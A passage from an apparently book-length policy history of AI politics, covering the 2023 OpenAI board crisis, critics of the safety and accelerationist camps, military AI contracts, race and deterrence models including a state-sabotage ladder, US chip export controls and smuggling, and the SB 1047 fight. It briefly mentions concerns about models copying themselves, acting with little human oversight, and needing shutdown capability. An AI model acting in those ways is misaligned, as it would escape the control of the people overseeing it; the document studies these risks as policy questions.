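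Some testimony fits this reading. During Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer brought up Toner's past connection with Open Philanthropy and its ties to the Amodei family. Sutskever recalled that an article Toner published in October 2023 criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and he had discussed with Altman whether she should leave. So Toner and Altman each had reason to want the other gone, and she did sympathise with Anthropic.

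The case against Altman came mostly from people outside effective altruism. Sutskever made the accusation, and Murati supplied most or all of his screenshots. Neither wanted Anthropic in charge. Altman, Sutskever and Murati had all signed the extinction statement six months before the accusation, so their dispute was not over whether AI might be catastrophic. Murati testified in 2026 that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Toner testified by video that there was no single cause, and described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Altman told the same court that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

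An outside inquiry by the law firm WilmerHale reached a similar view of the cause. The firm interviewed dozens of people, reviewed more than 30,000 documents and reported in March 2024 that the firing followed a loss of trust. Concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances did not cause it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024). According to OpenAI's summary, the old board had the right to fire Altman, but his conduct "did not mandate removal", and the directors had acted hastily without hearing his side. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) adds that the lawyers thought the board had acted in good faith. The new directors commissioned the inquiry and published only a summary, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed the evidence.

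The finding about product safety also makes a sharper distinction than the directors did. The directors relied on Altman to tell them whether OpenAI was being careful, so they could not oversee safety if they could not believe him. McCauley testified that they had "real doubts" about what he told them, at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Toner called safety "deeply related" to the mission, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk-OpenAI feud*.

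Their most specific example was weak. Sutskever's memo claimed that Altman had misled Murati about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed review by an internal safety board. Under questioning, Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether the model had been reviewed or whether Altman had opposed a review. He had relied on Murati's account without asking the others involved. He called the directors' process "rushed" and blamed their inexperience.

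The claim that the staff were accelerationists rests on one anonymous source. Employees also had jobs, colleagues and valuable shares to protect, and may have signed for those reasons.

The popular reading is better as an account of the consequences. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had told her it was dissolving both her team, which studied the risks of AGI, and the team responsible for keeping more capable AI under human control, and she left the company. But growing commercial pressure could have produced the same result without the crisis. Campbell said the company had been moving from research to products throughout her time there.

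The jury sided with Altman over Musk, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk had complained that OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict did not settle whether the directors were right to fire Altman.

### Critics of every camp

To some critics, the safety camp and the accelerationists are branches of one family. In 2023 Émile Torres, a philosopher, and Timnit Gebru, the former Google researcher, coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements. Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, an article in Imperial College London's student newspaper, lists them:

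- transhumanism
- Extropianism
- singularitarianism, the expectation of a runaway advance in machine intelligence
- cosmism, the hope that intelligence will spread through space
- rationalism
- effective altruism
- longtermism

Torres and Gebru argue that these movements grew from the same traditions and assumptions, which the industry no longer notices because it is immersed in them. They trace some of these ideas to twentieth-century eugenics. They would rather developers built systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test, than pursued a general intelligence.

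There is good evidence that accelerationists and those who warn about AI risk have common intellectual roots. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both on the Extropians' mailing list, and Bostrom and the founders of effective accelerationism share the hope of settling the stars. Both sides tend to assume that someone will build superintelligence.

But a shared origin does not show that a belief is false. The seven movements have produced people who want to ban superintelligence as well as people who want to build it as fast as possible, so the label is a poor guide to what their members will support. It also doesn't fit everyone who is worried, such as Hinton and Bengio, who came to the question through decades of work on neural networks.

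Gebru and the researchers Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell objected that the pause letter neglected the misuse of existing AI in favour of hypothetical threats, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. The letter had cited a paper by Bender and Gebru as evidence of AI's risks.

Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* contrasts "doomsayers" with "reformers", who worry about biased policing, software that marks down women's résumés and the low pay of contractors in Kenya who did traumatic work for OpenAI. It quotes the historian David Brock, who uses the term "wishful worries" for problems that would be nice to have compared with the real ones. The third faction, the "warriors", talks about national security, often with money at stake.

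Some of those who warned about future AI threats also raised present harms. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, Hendrycks wanted governments to deal with misinformation and malicious use while they prepared for worse. The pause letter also mentioned propaganda and lost jobs, and in October 2023 the Future of Life Institute joined the youth group Encode Justice in a letter about both present harms and future threats. Schneier on Security comes close to agreeing, concluding that society can tackle more than one problem at a time.

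The two agendas still conflict over the details of law. Liability and compulsory audits could help with both, but a rule that applies only to systems more powerful than GPT-4 does nothing about a biased résumé filter. Researchers could measure whether warnings of extinction take attention away from such filters, but the essay includes no such measurement. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 also made the division less clear, because it was a present harm of the kind the safety camp had predicted.

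The criticisms returned in the autumn of 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, by the software engineer Duncan (2026), argued that the loudest warnings come from a single internet subculture, the rationalists, whose members also staff the laboratories, safety institutes and charities. Duncan describes a winter ceremony in Berkeley in 2025, with a choir and readings, where the organiser told nearly 500 people that he did not think humanity would make it.

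If fifty experts learned their fears from the same forum, they do not provide fifty independent opinions. The shared source matters less for judging what any one of them knows. The researcher who resigned, for example, had spent three years training large models and gave up Anthropic shares that were two months from vesting.

Mathur suspects that advocates of regulation want to help write the rules, and mentions that Tallinn could make billions from his stake in Anthropic. Tallinn says he invests because he is terrified. Mathur also complains that both camps assume AI will become powerful enough to direct weapons, surveillance and science, an understanding the public has not shared in. The evidence for that assumption is much stronger than it was in 2023, which makes leaving the public out harder to defend. Amodei has since argued for slowing down out of the same concern, writing that society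 "must have a say" and needs time to deliberate.

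## The national-security case, 2018 to 2025

Google employees forced their company out of a military contract in 2018, five years before OpenAI's employees forced the return of Sam Altman. The US Department of Defense had started the programme, Project Maven, in April 2017 to bring machine learning into intelligence work. Robert Work, the deputy secretary who launched it, was worried about China's progress in military AI. Maven's software learned to pick out objects in drone video, and by December 2017 the project's staff had labelled 150,000 images by hand to train it. Google's share was worth only about $9 million, but in the spring of 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war", according to a commentary from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the West Point military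 academy.

Workers at Microsoft, IBM and Amazon also urged Google to withdraw, and on 1 June it told staff that it would not renew the contract, as Ivey recounts in *Cementing Silicon Valley Partnerships*. Palantir, which Peter Thiel and Alex Karp co-founded, took over the work. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract for the main Maven system from $480 million to $1.3 billion.

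### The founders who wanted the contracts

Thiel's circle thought Google's staff had endangered the country. In August 2018 Trae Stephens, a partner at Thiel's Founders Fund, argued on Axios' *Silicon Valley vs. The US Military* that technology workers were ostracising the military and that this could threaten national security. In 2017 he had co-founded Anduril, a weapons and surveillance company, with Palmer Luckey, the inventor of the Oculus virtual-reality headset, and the company joined Maven in 2018. Thiel wrote in the New York Times in 2019 that AI was a military technology, and attacked Google for opening an AI laboratory in Beijing while it abandoned the Pentagon.

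Andreessen's firm, a16z, turned the same view into an investment programme called American Dynamism, launched in 2022 to fund defence, aerospace and manufacturing start-ups. The firm describes 15 years of hostility between Silicon Valley and the military. It says this ended because of the pandemic, which exposed how little America could make for itself, and the war in Ukraine, where weapons changed within days. The firm owns shares in companies that sell to the Pentagon, so it profits from the change it describes.

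Google also moved toward the national-security advocates' position. In June 2018 it had promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025, when Demis Hassabis and a colleague wrote that democracies should lead in AI. That July the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's military work led to a dispute with the Pentagon in 2026.

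Karp and his Palantir colleague Nicholas Zamiska defended this position most fully in their 2025 book, *The Technological Republic*. They write that Silicon Valley owes its existence to the state, which paid for much of its early work on chips, rockets and networks because it needed them for the Cold War. Later engineers, they say, turned to online shopping, advertising and photo-sharing, where nobody would challenge them about the use of force. Karp and Zamiska blame this on an educated class that no longer wants to defend any idea of the nation. They argue that military strength in this century will depend on software, so the engineers who can write it have a duty to help defend the country that made their careers possible.

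*The Technological Republic* argues that AI weapons will be built regardless, leaving open only who builds them and for what purpose, and that America's enemies will not stop to debate the ethics. A reader can accept the book's claim that Silicon Valley owes a debt to the state and still reject this argument, since a citizen's duty to help defend the country doesn't oblige them to build any particular weapon. Alexander Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, who wrote the book, are also executives at Palantir, which sells the software they think the country needs. The Google employees who protested Project Maven could fairly reply that they were having the kind of argument about national purpose that the book complains nobody has any more.

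### The race argument

Behind all this is an argument that also appears in most objections to slowing AI down:

1. The most capable AI will decide which country has the stronger military.
2. China will keep developing AI whatever the United States does.
3. An American slowdown would therefore hand China the lead.

The conclusion that America should not slow down follows only if losing the lead would be worse than the extra danger of hurrying. People who make the argument often leave this premise out.

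In 1969 President Richard Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme without waiting for the Soviet Union, which went on to expand its own in secret. The second and third steps of the argument held in that case, but the first did not. America lost little by stopping because it already had nuclear weapons and had little use for biological ones. AI would be different if it could cancel out nuclear weapons. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest how it might, for example by revealing where submarines are hiding, tracking mobile missile launchers or making missile defence work. None of these systems exists, so the first step is still a forecast.

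Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the argument its most influential form in June 2024 with his long essay *Situational Awareness*. He had worked on alignment at OpenAI, which fired him that April. He began by estimating that the computing power used to train the best models was growing about threefold a year and that better algorithms added roughly another threefold, for a combined tenfold gain. If that continued for four years, models in 2027 would be as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 was ahead of GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent story. He thought it strikingly plausible that such models could do the work of an AI researcher. Hundreds of millions of copies might then make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less.

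He then turned to China, arguing that the American companies guarded their research so poorly that they were in effect giving it to Beijing. He wanted them to secure it, build their data centres in America or allied countries, and prepare for the government to take charge of the final stage by 2027 or 2028. He wanted the United States to have a lead partly for safety reasons. With a lead of one or two years, it could pause when something went wrong, but with only one or two months it would have to press on.

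Much of what he predicted about money and automation came to pass. By 2026 AI systems were helping to write and test their successors, and Anthropic's spending commitments alone ran to hundreds of billions of dollars. His political ideas fared worse, as private companies still owned the leading laboratories at the end of 2026 and the American lead over China was shorter than he wanted. Researchers estimated that lead at roughly six months, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal. His dates for a full intelligence explosion have not yet arrived.

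### What a race does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published eleven years before *Situational Awareness*, modelled how a race affects the care that developers take. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

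The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each loser, where *e* measures enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Take two teams with μ and *e* both equal to 1, and suppose that neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both choose the same *s*, each wins half the time. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e*. The price is that its AI becomes riskier in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. It stops cutting when the two effects balance:

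(s × e) / μ = 1 / n, which gives s = μ / (e × n)

Here *s* is one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both teams had kept complete safety, each would still have won half the time, with no risk of disaster and twice the expected payoff. But if one team kept complete safety, the other would gain by cutting its precautions slightly.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

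| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the model, disaster becomes more likely when there are more rivals, more enmity between them or more information, the last of which the paper describes as surprising. A team that knows it is weak takes more risk by lowering its safety standards, and when everyone's strength is public, a close contest pushes the leader to reduce safety too. But if capability counts for much more than risk-taking (a high μ) and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can lower the danger, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took more risk.

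The last column also bears on the hawks' argument. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and runs at safety *s*. To overtake, the second team must drop its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Losing is worth *s* × (1 − *e*). The second team gives up when these are equal, at *s* = Δ/*e*, so the leader can be that safe without being overtaken. A bigger lead allows more safety, as Aschenbrenner hoped. But if Washington doubles its lead from 0.2 to 0.4 by means that also double the enmity from 0.5 to 1, its safety stays at 0.4. The model supports holding China back only when doing so increases the lead by a larger proportion than the enmity.

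The model ignores that real developers can make some safety improvements without slowing down, and that a leader may not use its lead to be more careful. It also caps enmity at 1, which excludes teams that would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory. Cold War Americans who said "Better dead than Red" came close to that view. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that the same attitude could lead officials in an AI race to accept a double-digit chance of losing control. They prefer the standard that the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test, when some scientists feared the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. He would accept a risk of no more than three in a million.

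### Deterrence by sabotage

"Superintelligence Strategy" starts from the fact that states, unlike the teams in that model, can attack each other. Dan Hendrycks wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, so the paper brought a leader of the safety camp together with two men who had long pressed the Pentagon to adopt AI.

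*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects three other strategies. The first is a hands-off policy, with no testing rules and chips for sale to anyone, which the paper calls "neither a credible nor a coherent strategy" for national security. The second is a voluntary halt, which it expects to fail because armies want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger the halt, and because nobody could verify a treaty. The third is a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which a congressional advisory commission had proposed in 2024. The paper argues that China would see the compound from space and that many of the researchers inside would have to be Chinese nationals. Hausenloy raises a different objection, that such a project would move decisions from technical experts to bureaucrats and military planners just when expertise mattered most.

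Their alternative rests on a claim about how rivals would react. If one state builds a superintelligence and loses control of it, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. Since both outcomes threaten the rivals' survival, they have reason to wreck the project before it finishes. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and they think it already describes the position of the great powers. They set out a ladder of possible attacks:

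- spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings
- covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run or making chips fail more often
- open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that feed them
- missile strikes on the same targets
- threats against things that have nothing to do with AI

They argue that a state could not easily protect itself. Missiles can hit any data centre above ground, and building one underground would take three to five times as long and could push the cost to several hundred billion dollars. They want governments to keep the standoff stable by agreeing on the escalation ladder in advance, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals inspect them. AI systems might carry out the inspections and report only whether a site is training a forbidden model. They see the standoff as a way to buy time for such arrangements and do not expect it to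 last for decades.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that mutual threats of sabotage have some value because they slow both sides, whereas a race speeds both up. But it also argues that sabotage would only delay progress and could lead to war. If developers learned to resist hackers and saboteurs, the scheme would depend on threats of missile strikes, which would make it dangerously unstable.

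The comparison with nuclear weapons also has a weak point, because a nuclear power retaliates after its satellites detect a launch, while a state relying on MAIM has to attack before its rival finishes. It has to guess how close a training run is to producing something nobody has built. Inspections would improve that guess, but they would also show each side the other's progress, which raises the risk described in *Racing to the Precipice*. Which effect is stronger depends on whether states use what they learn to punish cheating or to decide how fast to develop AI.

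### Lead first, then bargain

Dario Amodei wanted America to win the AI race and use its lead to make everyone safer. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed an alliance of democracies that would secure its chip supply, build more powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The alliance would use AI to gain military superiority, then offer a share of the benefits to countries that accepted its terms, until the last holdouts had more to gain by joining. President Dwight Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme had made a similar offer of civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and cheap model, Amodei wrote that export controls could decide whether one country or two had the most powerful AI of 2026 and 2027.

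This answers the complaint that safety and rivalry conflict. In the model, a larger lead gives the leader room to be careful, and Amodei's bargain is supposed to reduce enmity afterwards. But Beijing would first have to watch the alliance gain military superiority and trust it to be generous later, and *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that a state in that position would turn to sabotage. Amodei could reply that a Chinese lead would be worse for everyone outside China and that his plan at least ends with an offer to Beijing. The plan also assumes that the leader will spend some of its lead on safety, and in 2024 he did not say when it should start doing so.

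### The quarrel over chips

Any American lead depends partly on computing power, and the hawks have disagreed about selling chips to China since the government began to restrict them. Opponents of the sales, including Amodei, think China has plenty of talented researchers but too few chips, so each chip sold eases its main weakness. According to Hausenloy, some apply the same reasoning to open-weight models, which give Chinese developers the results of American computing for free.

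Jensen Huang argues that the world's AI should run on American technology, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). He and his allies say that export controls hand the Chinese market to Huawei, which could use the income to improve its chips and sell them abroad. David Sacks took this side in the White House and measured victory by market share. Huang also has a lot of money at stake. He has estimated that China's AI chip market could be worth $50 billion in 2026, according to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip*.

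The U.S. government has alternated between the two. The table draws mainly on the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) and Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

| Date | US decision | Response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips and the equipment to make advanced chips | Nvidia slows the links between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sells China the A800 and H800; DeepSeek uses the H800 |
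| October 2023 | Restricts the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designs the H20 |
| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory; blacklists 140 more companies | |
| January 2025 | Biden's AI Diffusion Rule sorts the world into three tiers, with limits on computing power for most countries | Trump's officials announce in May that they will not enforce it |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | Trump approves H20 sales in August for 15 percent of the proceeds |
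| November 2025 | Blocks the B30A, a weaker version of Nvidia's newest design | |
| December 2025 | Trump allows the H200, a stronger chip than the H20, for a 25 percent fee | Beijing discourages purchases |
| November 2026 | Restricts remote use of American chips by Chinese companies | Nvidia tightens its own checks |

The early rules set a limit on chip performance, and Nvidia redesigned its chips to fall just below it. The government took a year to fix this flaw the first time. Chinese companies could also stockpile chips between the first signs of a new rule and the date it took effect.

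The H200 is the best test of the case for selling chips to China. According to Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025), administration officials saw it as a compromise between offering China the newest chips and offering none, which they thought would help Huawei. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours tight controls, estimated that the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20. Trump had already refused to allow sales of the B30A to China that autumn, and Huang responded by telling the Financial Times that China "will win" the AI race, citing its cheap electricity and lighter regulation.

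Beijing then told companies to buy H200s only when necessary, and by 24 February 2026 Nvidia had sold none there, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Later licensing data released by a House committee show that the US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Some of the approved chips may not have been delivered.

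Beijing's reluctance weakens the argument that sales keep China dependent, because it shows that the government does not intend to become dependent. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a forecast that domestic makers would supply half of China's AI chips in 2026, and attributes part of the push for domestic chips to American controls, which supports Huang's side. But in 2014, eight years before the first sweeping controls, China had already adopted a plan to lead the world in chips by 2030. The controls probably sped up a policy that would have existed without them.

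The fee also raised a legal problem, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids charging for licences. The government therefore requires the chips, which come from Taiwan, to pass through the United States for a security review, and collects the 25 percent as an import tariff. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) says a court might not accept this, but notes that the companies have little reason to sue because they could lose their licences if they won. The fee also does nothing to reduce any danger from China having the chips. Eric Hirschhorn, a Commerce Department official under President Barack Obama, told Reuters it was "a terrible mistake to trade off national security for advantages in trade".

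### How China got the chips anyway

The controls were never fully tested, because Chinese companies found other ways to get American computing power. Mint cites estimates from the Institute for Progress that in 2026 remote access supplied about 24 percent of China's AI computing and smuggling another 22 percent. Remote access was legal, so a Chinese company could rent time on Nvidia chips in Malaysia and train a model without any chip entering China. If the estimates are right, nearly half of China's AI computing came through these two gaps. Supporters of the controls can therefore argue that they failed for lack of enforcement, while opponents can say that controls always produce such gaps.

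Smuggling is hard to catch. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. In another case, an American officer went to a warehouse in Southeast Asia in December 2025 to check a customer's servers. According to the indictment, he found dummies bearing stickers taken from the real machines, which had gone to China. Only eight such officers worked worldwide in 2025, and the Commerce Department expects to have 20 by the end of 2026.

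On 15 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, announced a rule on remote access. Data centres anywhere in the world now need an American licence to supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that sellers need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American. Companies already renting computing power to Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence or stop serving them.

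BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) suggests that this unusual wording reflects a split within the government. It also notes that BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was outside its authority, and had asked Congress for a law to cover it. A court could therefore strike the rule down.

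The rule exempts purely commercial work, but the exemption will be hard to apply to companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which build advanced models alongside their shops and apps. Some people in the industry expect that smaller data centres will smuggle the chips into China if they lose their Chinese customers. The rule might then increase smuggling as it ends legal access, though smuggled chips are at least harder to get and to repair.

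A scandal at Nvidia gave hawks who favour denial their best opportunity. Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that American authorities were investigating for smuggling. The company reinstated him 11 days later, after the White House intervened. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said he had not seen clearly enough "Nvidia's place in geopolitics". He conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China, but denied that the company had knowingly helped them. The next day Trump said nothing in the testimony warranted Huang's departure, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling to China*.

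Congress may now take some of these decisions away from the president. The Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act would both tighten controls on chip exports and have support in both parties, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia has opposed proposals to make companies verify where their chips are, but on 30 November it said it would require cloud companies outside the United States to use its own location-verification tool, as Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026) reports.

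## The first fights over AI law, 2023 to 2025

Export rules limited where American chips could go, but no federal rule required companies to report the AI models they trained on them until President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. For the next two years the three camps fought over that order, over bills in California and New York, and over whether states should legislate on AI at all.

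### Biden's order and its critics

The reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in the Federal Register (2023) also covers clusters that can perform 10²⁰ operations a second, which could train such a model in about 12 days at full speed. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about current and planned training runs, who held the model weights and how they protected the weights from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Until the government had written standards for these tests, companies had to report what they had learned about whether a model could find software flaws, copy itself or help someone make biological weapons.

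The safety camp feared self-replication, but the order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a national-defence law from the Korean War. Another clause told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreigners who trained large models on their machines. That was an early attempt to close the gap that the remote-access rule of November 2026 addresses. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had helped draft the order in a year when RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy. This gives some support to the complaint that effective altruists influenced the order, although RAND had also advised the military since the 1940s.

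The order did not require anyone to get permission to train or release a model. Andreessen's firm, a16z, nevertheless sent Biden a letter of protest, which the heads of the start-ups Replit and Mistral and the e-commerce company Shopify also signed, according to Stars and Stripes (2023). Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, expected the reports to make new technology slower and more expensive to develop. Ben Horowitz called parts of the order, including its approach to open-source software, "stunningly obviously regulatory capture" in an interview for Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024).

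The charge was premature, because in August 2024 a16z itself could name only three models that had probably used even 3 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a third of the threshold, and the order restricted no open model. But as computing gets cheaper, a threshold that counts only operations will eventually catch small companies. Trump removed the problem by rescinding the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

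### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wanted to go beyond reporting requirements. Three organisations sponsored his 2024 bill, SB 1047, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) took its threshold of 10²⁶ operations from Biden's order and added a second condition, that the computing power had cost more than $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further) became responsible for the result only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million.

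The bill aimed to prevent what it called critical harms:

- mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime for a person
- other grave harms of comparable severity

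Harm did not count if the model had only provided information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol with secrets removed. Before release, it would have had to test the model, record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and add safeguards. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026 it would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. Companies would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and they could not have punished employees who took concerns to the state. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check who was renting enough power to train such a model.

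Liability rested on "reasonable care", the standard that American courts already apply in negligence cases. A court would consider the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The state's attorney general could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the training computation for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, but only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. If that computation cost $200 million, the maximum penalty would be $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one, on top of damages.

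The comparison with other developers would have written Amodei's race to the top into law, since any company that improved its protocol would have raised the standard for its rivals. It could also have lowered the standard. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which would have made other companies' weaker promises easier to defend.

### Who backed it and who fought it

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig called the bill the "bare minimum". In their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they pointed out that no company would need a licence, that developers would assess their own risks and that a catastrophe would not automatically make them liable. They argued that if the dangers were science fiction, companies should have no objection to being accountable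 for them. That isn't quite right, because a company has to pay auditors and lawyers whether or not the danger is real.

Elon Musk also supported the bill, though it would have applied to xAI. He called it "a tough call" and cited the risk to the public (Fortune, 2024). Supporters included more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women, according to the sponsors' list reproduced in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

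Andreessen's firm set up a website against SB 1047 and wrote Wiener a long letter on 2 August. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the thresholds would soon reach start-ups, much as 1990s export controls on "supercomputers" would have covered today's phones. That comparison suits Biden's order better than SB 1047, which had a cost condition, so a model that became cheap to train would have dropped out of its scope. The firm also noted that many start-ups had raised more than $100 million, but raising that sum is different from spending it on training one model. Its objection to the fine-tuning rule was sound at the time, because the bill did not yet set a minimum cost for fine-tuning.

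The firm's other main argument was that the law already punishes people who build bioweapons or attack computer networks, so the state should pursue those who misuse a model rather than its maker. Anthropic (2024) had answered this in a letter ten days earlier, arguing that a laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from using a laptop, but a developer can train a model to refuse and so owes the public some effort to do it. The answer is weaker for open weights, since users can train the refusals away. Meta, which published its models' weights, complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

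OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill on national-security grounds. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that federal agencies had the expertise to judge weapons risks and that competing state rules would weaken America against China. He listed three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported, which would have backed a government testing institute, research resources and AI education. None would have put duties on OpenAI comparable to those in the state bill. OpenAI's chief executive had asked the Senate for a licensing system the year before.

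Opponents often described the bill as regulatory capture by the leading companies, but Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that all the major AI companies were lobbying against it or belonged to trade groups that were. It adds that a16z and Y Combinator, which claimed to speak for small companies, both owned stakes in OpenAI. Y Combinator organised a letter claiming that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, which Wiener called "categorically false". The early text did require executives to certify their risk assessments under penalty of perjury, but perjury means lying on purpose.

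Some Democrats opposed the bill too. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren objected that it focused on hypothetical catastrophes and largely ignored discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs. Timnit Gebru and other critics of AI's present harms had said much the same about the pause letter.

### How Anthropic's letters changed the bill

In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic offered to support the bill only if legislators rewrote much of it. The company argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked, so state officials who prescribed them in advance might lock the industry into bad ones. It wanted companies to write their own plans and to be liable if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the sponsors, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments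 Overview*. The final text included some of Anthropic's requests.

| Anthropic's request | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division, a new regulator | Accepted, but an existing agency took over its main tasks, under a nine-member board |
| Before any catastrophe, let the state act only on missing or ignored safety plans, false statements and imminent dangers | Partly accepted: fines required harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general could still seek court orders earlier |
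| Make the quality of a safety plan count in judging reasonable care | Accepted |
| Remove the perjury penalty | Accepted |
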